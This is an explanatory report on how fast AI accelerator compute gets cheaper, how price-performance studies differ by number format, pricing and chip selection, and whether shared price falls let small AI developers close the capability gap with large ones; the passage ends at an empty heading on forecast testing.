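# Falling AI Hardware Costs and the Capability Gap Between Developers

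## How cheaper compute could narrow the gap between developers

An AI accelerator is a chip built or used mainly for training and running AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for computer graphics and are now common in data centres. Google makes its own type, the tensor processing unit (TPU). The computing power that a dollar buys on such chips has grown for about two decades. A model that only a rich company can afford to train today will cost far less to train in ten years, and people often argue that this growth lets developers with small budgets catch up with the largest ones. But the rich company also benefits from falling chip prices, and by then it will be training something else. Whether the gap narrows depends on what each developer spends and on what the extra computing power is good for.

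### What compute is, and why more of it has helped

"Compute" is short for computational resources. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a floating-point number, the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines the term slightly more broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so a chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.

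Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For language models, researchers usually estimate it as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments of the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 22 times as much. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, 10,000 chips running at full speed would train GPT-4 in 24 days. Large clusters do not reach full speed, so training would take longer. Epoch AI's figures are estimates because developers often publish too little for a direct calculation. Where it has to infer compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on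 average.

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time it runs. It attracted less interest than training compute until the arrival of reasoning systems, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer and so use far more operations per question.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. More compute lets developers train larger models on more text. These models pick up rarer patterns, and their loss falls along a fairly regular curve, called a scaling law, in which each further improvement requires a multiple of the compute needed for the last. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a scaling law in which ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss that training can remove.

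The same pattern appears in test results. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ten times the training compute was associated with 2.2 times the odds of a right answer (a rise of 0.79 in log-odds). At that rate, a score of 50% would rise to 69%, and a score of 90% to 95%. The paper attributes 80–90% of performance differences among the top-scoring models to compute. Across all 809 models the share was 32%, because developers differ in skill and models from the same developer differ even more.

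Those data stop in early 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, finds that gains since then have come increasingly from post-training (the refinement of a model after its first, largest round of training) and from inference compute (the compute used to run a trained model). Both use the same accelerators as the first round of training, so chip prices matter as much as before, but the amount of compute used to train a model is now a less reliable guide to its capabilities.

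### From dollars to performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the route from money to a working model into two conversions. A developer invests *i* dollars and gets a budget of *b* operations:

b = f_h(i)

Here f_h is the hardware's price-performance, the computing performance obtained per dollar. The developer then turns those operations into a model with performance *p*:

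p = f_a(b)

The function f_a represents algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Combining it with f_h gives p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time, f_h because chips get better for their price and f_a because researchers find methods that need fewer operations.

Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall. Most of that fall came from better algorithms rather than cheaper chips. They also report that accelerator price-performance doubled about every two years, while the compute needed to reach that accuracy halved every nine months. Over four years, chips account for a factor of 4 and algorithms for a factor of about 40, which multiply to 160, close to the observed fall. Attributing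 the whole fall to cheaper chips would overstate their effect about fifty times.

A gain in either function has an access effect, which lowers the cost of a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which raises the performance a given budget can buy. If the price of compute halves, a training run that cost $10 million now costs $5 million, and a developer who still has $10 million can train with twice as many operations. On a graph of performance against investment, both effects come from the same shift of the curve, measured horizontally for access and vertically for performance. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) defined both effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, and Pilz and colleagues later applied them to compute.

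People who expect small developers to catch up tend to consider only the access effect. Pilz and colleagues illustrate a second effect with a scenario involving three actors: a large compute investor who pushes the frontier, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and a compute-limited actor such as an academic or a hobbyist. In their scenario, a useful "Capability X" appears in any model whose performance passes a certain level.

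At time 0, nobody can afford the level needed for capability X. By time 1, efficiency has improved enough for the large investor to reach it, while the other two actors have also improved but still fall short. The secondary actor reaches it at time 2 and the individual at time 3. The order of the three actors stays the same throughout, and by time 3 the large investor can do things that nobody could do at time 1.

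### Why the ratio stays at 1,000

The arithmetic behind this story is short. Suppose a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP. A developer who spends $1 million gets 10²³ FLOP, and one who spends $1 billion gets 10²⁶, which is 1,000 times as much. Now the price of compute halves. They get 2 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁶, and the ratio is still 1,000. No shared price fall, however steep, can change it, because the price cancels out of the fraction. (The absolute difference in operations has doubled, for what that is worth.)

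The delay between the two developers stays constant as well. For $1 million to buy what $1 billion buys today, the price of compute has to halve about ten times, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. At one halving every two years, that takes 20 years, and the same delay applies to whatever the large developer trains next. If algorithmic efficiency also improves at the ImageNet pace and everyone benefits from it, the delay is shorter, at about five and a half years, but remains constant.

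The ratio of compute is therefore certain to stay constant, but the gap in results depends on how results respond to compute. The following illustration uses the same two developers, a 1,000-fold fall in price, and the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated for exam scores, with the small developer starting at 50%. It extends far beyond the range of their data.

| Measure | Before the price fall | After a 1,000-fold fall |
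|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10²³ against 10²⁶ FLOP: 1,000 times | 10²⁶ against 10²⁹ FLOP: 1,000 times |
| Exam score | 50% against 91%: 41 points | 91% against 99%: 8 points |
| Wrong answers | 50% against 9%: 6 times as many | 9% against 0.9%: 10 times as many |
| A task that takes 10²⁵ FLOP of training | Only the large developer succeeds | Both succeed |

The same fall in price leaves the gap unchanged, narrows it, widens it or eliminates it, depending on the row. The effect also depends on where the small developer starts. If it had initially scored about 1% on the exam, the same fall would have widened the gap in scores from 8 points to 41.

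### When a shared price fall does narrow the gap

The last row of the table covers fixed thresholds. If all that matters is whether a developer can do a particular thing, the access effect eventually lets smaller developers do it, and the leader's further progress makes no difference. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) applies this to dangerous uses. Once a model can reliably automate a phishing campaign, further improvements may matter much less than that initial ability. Thresholds do not help small developers at every stage, though. Tucker and colleagues point out that if an efficiency gain allows only one or two firms to make a viable product, it will concentrate the market, at least until the next gain.

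A ceiling on performance could also narrow the gap between developers. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then no developer has been able to gain a meaningful lead in reading digits, whatever its budget. Pilz and colleagues distinguish technical ceilings, where the model has nothing more to learn from the data, from practical ones, where the model still improves but nobody benefits. For example, a voice-controlled device with a fixed list of commands gains nothing from better recognition of rare words. Practical ceilings are probably more important, because the main study that Pilz and colleagues cite for technical ones found the effect only in a simplified experiment.

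Even without a ceiling on performance, returns to compute can diminish so fast that a 1,000-fold advantage makes little difference, which is the case Gundlach and colleagues model formally. But returns diminish on some measures of a skill and not on others. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, even if the leader's spending grows exponentially, but never closes on many measures without one. They imagine two software engineers who use the same coding agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be correct. Her measure stops at 100%, so a cheap model will eventually serve her as well as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks and will keep paying for the best model. Similarly, any budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so the gap between engines no longer matters against human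 players, although a stronger engine still beats a weaker one.

Where people are paid for beating a rival, the relevant measure is their performance relative to that rival. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading and litigation as examples of fields where a tiny advantage can win the whole prize. An efficiency gain that all competitors share doesn't change their ranking, so cheaper compute doesn't help the runner-up.

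Cheaper compute can also let new developers enter, which is clearest when counting the developers that reach a fixed FLOP threshold. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* gives two legal examples of such thresholds: the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk", and the 10²⁶ FLOP at which a US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report. GPT-4 was once the only publicly disclosed model at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33, from about a dozen developers. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. New entrants narrow the gap between the leader and the typical competitor, but their arrival is weak evidence of the effect of chip prices, because their budgets were growing too.

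### How to test the claim

Pilz and colleagues begin with three assumptions that don't hold in practice, and later relax them: spending stays constant, everyone shares equally in efficiency gains, and developers have only the models they train themselves. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023. That is a 22-fold rise over a period in which the cost per operation, falling at its usual pace, would have dropped less than threefold. Large developers keep their algorithmic advances secret, and some design their own chips, so they pay a different price. Small developers can rent access to a leading model or download one whose developer has released its weights (its parameters). They can also use distillation, which means training a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this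 with as few as 1,000 examples.

Several of these channels can close a gap while chip prices stand still. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a fixed, modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers in little more than two years. That is a fall in operations, before anyone has looked at what an operation costs. A fair test of the hardware claim has to keep the channels apart, and it can proceed like this:

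1. Measure how fast compute gets cheaper, in FLOP per inflation-adjusted dollar, with the same number format and the same kind of price throughout.
2. Fit a rule that allows projection. A time trend assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year; a learning curve assumes that it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Check the hardware assumptions in published AI forecasts against the result.
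3. Convert the projected price into the cost of repeating a known model, first with hardware gains alone and then with algorithmic gains added.
4. Set a fixed-budget developer, whose compute spending stays constant, against a frontier developer, who trains the most capable models and spends more every year.
5. Replace the market price with what each developer really pays.
6. Compare the prediction with measured gaps. The capability gap is the difference between two developers' models on a stated measure at one date, and the capability lag is the time a follower needs to reach a level the frontier has already reached.

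The last step depends on what convergence means. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) distinguishes developers becoming alike in overall level from developers becoming alike in their particular strengths, and one can happen without the other. If falling hardware prices were the only factor, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget would be 20 years behind at the pace used above. If such a developer is only two years behind, something other than cheaper chips explains most of the difference.

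## Measuring how fast compute gets cheaper

A price-performance figure divides a chip's speed by its price, and both can be measured in more than one way. One example is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU that, together with the closely related H200, accounted for more than half of all tracked spending on AI chips in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI puts its 2023 price at $30,000. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lists its top speed on 16-bit numbers as about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second (FLOP/s), which comes to 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. The chip is about 15 times slower on 32-bit numbers, which lowers the figure to 2.2 × 10⁹, and twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which raises it to 6.6 × 10¹⁰.

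That is a thirtyfold spread for one chip at one price. A trend can still be valid if every chip in the series is measured the same way, but it becomes unreliable if the definition changes partway through, as it often has in this field.

Studies also report results in different units. If price-performance doubles every T years, it grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year, so a doubling time of two years means 41% a year. A tenfold gain takes 3.3 times as long as a doubling. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 32-bit speed per dollar rose by 31% a year. They cite an estimate by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues that the price of a unit of GPU speed fell by about 24% a year. This is nearly the same rate, since a 24% fall in price means about 32% more speed per dollar (1/0.76 = 1.32). In Baily's sample, which includes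 consumer chips, speed grew 23% a year at almost constant prices, while Nvidia's data-centre GPUs got 51% faster and 15% more expensive each year.

### Peak speed and delivered speed

Almost every long series uses peak speed, which is the number of arithmetic units on a chip times the operations each performs per clock cycle times the clock rate. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), from a group that researches the future of AI, calculates this for an older Nvidia chip, the K40m. It multiplies 15 blocks of 64 units by two operations per cycle and 745 million cycles per second to get 1.43 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

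Real programs run below a chip's peak speed. Epoch AI cites a range of 20% to 70% of peak for AI training and 5% to 20% for common supercomputing work. Nvidia's peak figures assume the "boost" clock speed, which a chip can hold only briefly before it overheats, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

Using peak speed instead of delivered speed distorts a growth rate only if utilisation (the share of peak speed that a program achieves) changes over time. If typical utilisation fell from 50% to 35% over ten years, a measured gain of 40% a year would be a delivered gain of 35% a year.

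Utilisation also affects how many operations a dollar buys in total, which is FLOP/s per dollar multiplied by the chip's working life in seconds and by its utilisation. At 40% utilisation and with the two-year life that Epoch AI assumed in 2023, the H100 yields about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar of purchase price. Assuming a longer life for every chip raises the totals but doesn't change the trend.

Some newer benchmarks measure delivered speed directly. AA-AgentPerf, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, replays recorded coding-agent sessions on a system to find the largest number of agents it can serve at once within set response times. Its main figure is agents per megawatt, so calculating agents per dollar also requires a price. Nobody has comparable results for chips from 2007, so the long series have to use peak speed.

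### Number formats

A computer can store a number in 32 bits (the format FP32), 16 bits (FP16), 8 bits or fewer. Fewer bits mean less precision, but the circuits are smaller and each number takes less time to move, so a chip can do more operations per second. Training an AI model needs much less precision than simulating the weather. Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic to its data-centre GPUs in 2016 and tensor cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, in 2017. Each first-generation tensor core could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third in one clock cycle, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps.

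Epoch AI found that chips using tensor cores ran on average 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, and 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers, as the same chips did with ordinary FP32. An eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress at the historical pace of one doubling every 2.3 years, but a developer gets it only once, when switching from FP32 to a 16-bit format.

The estimated rate at which compute gets cheaper depends on the number format and type of operation measured. Using GPU market prices, AI Impacts estimated that a tenfold fall in the price per unit of speed takes about 17 years for FP32, 10 years for FP16, and 5 years for the 16-bit multiply-and-add operations that tensor cores perform. The three estimates cover largely the same chips over overlapping periods. AI Impacts suspected that the 16-bit rates were faster because designers were catching up by giving more of each chip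 to that format.

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, writing for Epoch AI in 2022, disagreed about the size of the difference. Price-performance doubled every 2.3 years among the 91 GPUs for which they had both a price and a 16-bit speed, against 2.46 years for FP32 in their full set. They argued that the earlier, faster multiply-and-add estimate relied on about nine data points, too few to trust. That criticism is fair, but their own 16-bit estimate, with an interval of 1.7 to 3.6 years, is also too imprecise to detect a moderate difference.

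Number format can also change which chip looks best. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer card, was the best buy for FP32 in Epoch AI's 2023 data, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 offers about ten times as much performance per dollar on 4-bit integers.

The most quoted figure in this area compares chips using different number formats. It comes from the 2024 version of "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, according to which AI computing performance grew 1,000-fold in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues show that this compares the P100 of 2016, which performs 19 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with the B200 of 2024, which performs 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. The B200 figure also counts sparsity, a trick that skips zeros and doubles the nominal speed on suitable data. Dividing by four for the shorter numbers and by two for sparsity leaves a gain of about 130-fold,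 or 84% a year instead of 138%. These gains are in speed per chip and don't account for chip prices.

One way to compare chips consistently is to use the same number format for all of them. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses peak FP32 performance throughout and warns that modern training usually runs faster, at lower precision. Another way is to multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, which gives its Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure that US export rules also use. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so changing only the format usually leaves TPP the same.

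### Which price, and in which dollars

Launch prices are easy to date, but buyers may pay a different price. AI Impacts collected launch prices and 38,138 observed retail prices for 352 GPUs from 2011 to early 2020. It then tracked the cheapest hardware on sale, after discarding the lowest 5% of observations because a few cards at unusual discounts have little bearing on AI. Launch prices implied that the price of FP32 compute falls tenfold in 12.5 years, while retail prices implied 17 years.

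Part of the difference came from the starting dates. When both series started in 2011, the launch-price figure was 13.5 years. Cryptocurrency miners pushed retail prices up in 2017, but leaving out the affected years only changed the retail figure from 17 years to 16. Retail prices can fall more slowly than launch prices even though they include later discounts, because a discount lowers the level of a series but does not necessarily make it fall faster. The best retail price was already below the best launch price in 2011.

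Data-centre chips are harder to price because Nvidia often announces no list price and large buyers negotiate in private. Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped about a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis for this reason. For chips that developers could only rent, Epoch AI estimated prices from Google's July 2023 cloud prices, assuming a 40% profit margin. Rental prices also reflect margins and shortages, which are better treated as part of what each developer actually pays.

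Chips need a server to run, so another Epoch AI comparison divides the cost of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. The resulting cost per GPU includes the CPUs, the casing and the links between the chips. If those parts account for a rising share of the total, a price series for bare chips overstates how fast compute gets cheaper.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. An H100 rated at 700 watts and running for two years uses about 12,300 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $980, or 3% of the price of the chip. Cooling and buildings add more. The sources differ on whether energy costs fall faster or slower than chip prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed per watt grew faster than speed per dollar, while in Epoch AI's 2023 data for FP32, speed per dollar grew faster. Because electricity is only a few per cent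 of the total, neither finding would change the trend much.

The inflation adjustment is also small over short periods. It raises the measured gain because a dollar used to buy more. In Epoch AI's recent data, price-performance grew 45% a year in current dollars and 49% in constant dollars. Del Sozzo and colleagues use current dollars. If inflation were 2.5% a year, their 41% annual growth for 16-bit arithmetic would become 44%.

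The choice of price index determines what an inflation-adjusted price measures. Our World in Data uses US consumer prices, after some internal debate, because no index exists for AI goods and services as a whole. Adjusting for consumer prices compares the price of compute with what else the money could have bought. For its server comparison, Epoch AI used a producer price index for the data industry, which shows how GPU prices changed relative to other prices in that industry.

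### Which chips to count

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu merged two databases into a set of 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released between 2006 and 2021. They fitted the same kind of trend to FP32 price-performance for the whole set and for two subsets. Across the whole set, price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 26 models that researchers had used in well-known machine-learning work, it doubled every 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13). For the 57 models that offered the most speed per dollar in the month they were released, it doubled every 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52).

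They preferred the figure for the whole set, about 2.5 years, because a trend through only the cards that AI laboratories used can also reflect changes in which cards they chose. If laboratories used mid-range cards in 2012 and the best available ones in 2020, that trend would rise faster than the technology improved. In Epoch AI's data, the older machine-learning GPUs are in fact mid-range for their time, and the newer ones are near the top. The same caution applies to every later series.

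Studies also define "top" chips differently. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu meant those with the best value, while Del Sozzo and colleagues meant the fastest GPU of each year, regardless of price. The launch price of these fastest GPUs rose by 22.7% a year, compared with 14.8% for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs generally. Their speed grew faster than that of the rest, but their speed per dollar grew two to three percentage points a year more slowly.

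The measured rate also depends on which chips the dataset includes. Epoch AI's current database holds over 180 accelerators. A GPU or TPU qualifies if developers trained a notable AI model on it or if a major cloud provider rents it out for machine learning, and Epoch AI adds others whose makers clearly built them for AI. A plain trend line through such a dataset counts each chip model once, whether its maker sold a few thousand units or a few million.

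### What the studies found

The table puts the main results in common units. The conversions are arithmetic.

| Study | Chips | Arithmetic | Doubling time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest on sale, 2011–2020 | 32-bit | 5.1 years | 15% |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest on sale, 2015–2020 | 16-bit | 3.0 years | 26% |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest on sale, 2015–2020 | 16-bit multiply-and-add | 1.5 years | 58% |
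| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.46 years | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit | 2.07 years | 40% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 best-value GPUs | 32-bit | 2.95 years | 26% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine-learning accelerators | 32-bit | 2.1 years | 39% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 2.5 years | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 2.0 years | 41% |
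| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 accelerators, weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | Speed × bits | 1.7 years | 49% |

The 2023 study covered 47 accelerators, but only 33 had a usable price. Its 90% range for the doubling time is 1.6 to 2.9 years. Rahman's 2024 study, also for Epoch AI, is titled *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. Most of the 32-bit results in the table are therefore compatible with each other and with an improvement of roughly 30% to 40% a year.

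The 16-bit rate from Del Sozzo and colleagues is well above the 30% that they attribute to Epoch AI for the same format, and the difference is larger for speed alone. They found that 16-bit speed grew by 62% a year, whereas Rahman had found 36% in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*.

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons. First, Epoch AI's data covered about 170 devices of many types, some rarely used for AI, while the 102 GPUs in their own data are all Nvidia data-centre models, the industry's standard equipment. Second, Epoch AI fitted separate trends for ordinary arithmetic units and tensor cores, while Del Sozzo and colleagues made one series that follows the ordinary units until tensor cores appear and then switches to those. For chips released before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware, they used the 32-bit speed.

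They defend the single series on the grounds that both kinds of unit compete for the same area on the chip, so a designer who adds one gives up some of the other. The series seems right as a history of what a buyer could get, but it is a risky basis for projection. They put the combined boost from 16-bit hardware and tensor cores at roughly tenfold, and a one-off tenfold gain adds about 14% a year to the end-to-end growth of an 18-year series. Projecting that rate forward assumes another such jump. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their own trends will continue, because shorter number formats and multi-part chips are short-term remedies that may soon run out.

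### The memory-bandwidth limit

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data travel between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units. For the H100 it is about 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second, so the chip has to perform about 300 operations on every byte it fetches to sustain its peak 16-bit speed. Training can come near this ratio because it processes large batches of text together. A language model writing an answer for one user performs about two operations per parameter for each token, and a 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes. That is one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Providers reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, which lets the chip perform more operations on each parameter it fetches.

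Bandwidth has grown far more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth doubled every 3.4 years, while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. Epoch AI's 2023 study found the same pattern with other chips, with doubling times of about 4 years for bandwidth and 2.3 years for 32-bit speed.

The contrast is greater per dollar. On Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year, doubling in about nine years, and memory capacity per dollar grew by 9% a year. Bandwidth grew about twice as fast with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Nvidia has used in these GPUs since 2016, as with the older type of memory, but chips with HBM cost more, and the per-dollar trends for the two types are almost the same. A task that depends entirely on bandwidth has therefore become cheaper at a fifth of the rate implied by the 16-bit series.

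Shorter number formats also help here, because halving the bits per number doubles how many numbers fit in each byte. But memory supply has itself become a constraint. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that HBM and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor), not the processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues expect the memory chip shortage to raise prices.

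The latest hardware may have reversed the long-run pattern for one kind of work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page describes an index of inference performance, introduced in November 2026, that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. On that index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If both figures cover the same chips, the useful work per unit of peak speed rose by about 77%, and a peak-speed series would have missed this gain. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only one year and one type of workload.

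### Weighting by what people bought

Epoch AI's most recent series replaces the question "what do new chips offer?" with "what did the average dollar buy?". For each quarter Q, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divides it by all the money spent on them:

performance per dollar (Q) = Σᵢ TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q) / Σᵢ priceᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q)

Here i runs over 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. The result is an average weighted by spending. In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent $0.76 billion on Nvidia's A100, $1.83 billion on the H100 and $1.19 billion on everything else. Their performance per dollar was 0.63, 0.80 and 1.28 times that of an H100 at its 2025 price. Weighting each figure by its share of the $3.78 billion total gives an average of 0.92.

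The same sum for the last quarter of 2025 gives 2.33. That is a 2.5-fold rise over two and three-quarter years, or about 40% a year. Epoch AI's own figure is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, and the dashboard Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still carried that rate in November 2026. Both numbers come from the same data. The 49% is the slope of a straight line through the logarithms of all twelve quarters, and that line does not pass through the end points:

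| Quarter | Average from the sales data | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Q1 2024 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Q3 2024 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Q1 2025 | 1.60 | 1.58 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.33 | 2.14 |

The fitted line starts 22% below the real value and ends 8% below it, so it rises more steeply than the data do from end to end. The fitted rate is more robust than an end-to-end rate, which depends entirely on the first and last quarters. The first quarter was unusual because nearly a third of the money went on the "everything else" group, which gave good value, before the rush for H100s pulled the average down to 0.87. Starting one quarter later would give an end-to-end rate of 48% a year.

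Price-performance didn't grow at either rate in any actual year. It grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year, as Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the GB200 and GB300) took over most of the spending. The H100's price-performance rose only from 0.80 to 1.00 in three years, through modest price cuts and inflation. Nearly all of the growth came from buyers moving to newer products. The data contain only one change of generation, and the interval of 36% to 66% reflects the scatter of twelve quarters around a line, so it is little help in predicting when the next generation will arrive or how good it will be.

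Number formats still affect the results, even with the TPP measure. Epoch AI states that the GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the closely related B300 at 14,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and 4,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, but here it more than triples it. On the TPP measure, which multiplies speed by the number of bits, these figures are about 184 and 118 times the P100's 16-bit performance, so the GB300's score seems to be based on 4-bit arithmetic. For a developer who trains in 8 bits, that score would be about 1.5 instead of 2.33. The average for the last quarter of 2025 would then be 1.9, and growth between the start and end of the period would be about 30% a year.

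Some of the prices are less precise than the formula suggests. Epoch AI uses one representative price per chip, with yearly changes only for the H100 and H200. It prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay to procure them, which makes those chips look cheaper relative to Nvidia's. It also counts chips when they are sold, though some are not installed in a data centre until months later.

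### Which series for which question

The pace of the technology itself is best measured with a fixed number format and a wide set of chips, which gives a rate of about 30% a year. The sales-weighted series suits questions about what the industry's money has recently bought. It would be a poor guide for a university group that buys consumer cards, because the group's costs follow retail prices for the best-value models. None of these studies has measured those prices since early 2020.

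The 41% figure from Del Sozzo and colleagues is suitable for describing the history of training on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, including the gains from new number formats. For the cost of running a model, memory bandwidth per dollar or a benchmark of delivered speed is more informative than any of the FLOP series, at least while memory is the bottleneck.

The claim that small developers will catch up is about training costs over a decade or more, so it needs a rate that can be reliably projected that far. The more recent estimates of growth in compute per dollar fall within 30% to 49% a year. A thousandfold fall in the price of compute takes 26 years at the lower rate and 17 years at the higher.

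## Fitting a learning curve to accelerator prices

To project the price of compute 17 or 26 years ahead, a forecaster has to choose between two rules, the time trend and the learning curve. The formula for the time trend is

C(t) = C₀ e^(−mt)

Here C₀ is the initial cost, t is time in years and m is the rate of decline. If compute per dollar grows by 49% a year, m is ln 1.49, or about 0.40, and the price of a unit of compute falls by 33% a year. People often call this rule Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.

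Wright's law, or the learning curve, replaces time with production:

C = a X^(−b)

X is cumulative output, which means every unit made since production began, and a is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the percentage fall per doubling:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

With b = 0.32 the learning rate is 20%, so a product that costs $100 after 1,000 units costs $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000. Each doubling takes twice as many more units as the one before. At constant annual output, costs therefore fall more and more slowly, whereas under the time trend they keep falling at the same pace.

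Theodore Wright proposed the rule in 1936 after studying aeroplane manufacture. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, as workers gained experience and got better tools. Nvidia brings out a new design every couple of years, so applying Wright's law to accelerators extends it beyond the case he considered.

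### Why the two rules usually fit equally well

Suppose cumulative output grows exponentially at rate g, so that X = X₀ e^(gt). Solving for time gives t = ln(X/X₀)/g, and putting that into the time trend gives

C = C₀ (X/X₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with b = m/g. Devendra Sahal pointed out the equivalence in 1979. If the price of compute falls at a rate of m = 0.40 and cumulative output grows at a rate of g = 1.0 (2.7-fold a year), a plot of price against output shows a perfect learning curve with a learning rate of 24%, even if production had no effect on price.

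The condition holds for most products. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, and found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. When they measured b, m and g separately, b was close to m/g.

Cumulative output is also much smoother than annual output, because one bad year barely changes a total built up over decades. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives an approximation for this. If annual output grows at an average rate g with random variation σ_q, cumulative output varies by only σ_q √tanh(g/2). For DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, annual output varied by about 25% around its trend. The formula predicts 14% for cumulative output, and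 the measured value was 13%.

Researchers can distinguish Wright's law from the time trend only when output growth changes sharply. Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly after a slump in sales and faster after a boom, while the time trend predicts the same rate of decline in both cases. Even a clear result would leave the direction of causation open, because lower prices also increase sales. The best evidence would come from a change in output that price didn't cause, such as one due to a large military order or an export ban.

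Lafond and colleagues mention evidence for both the time trend and Wright's law. One study found that technologies can improve considerably while production hardly accumulates, which supports the time trend. Another found that Wright's law gave far better forecasts than the time trend.

### Testing the rules as forecasts

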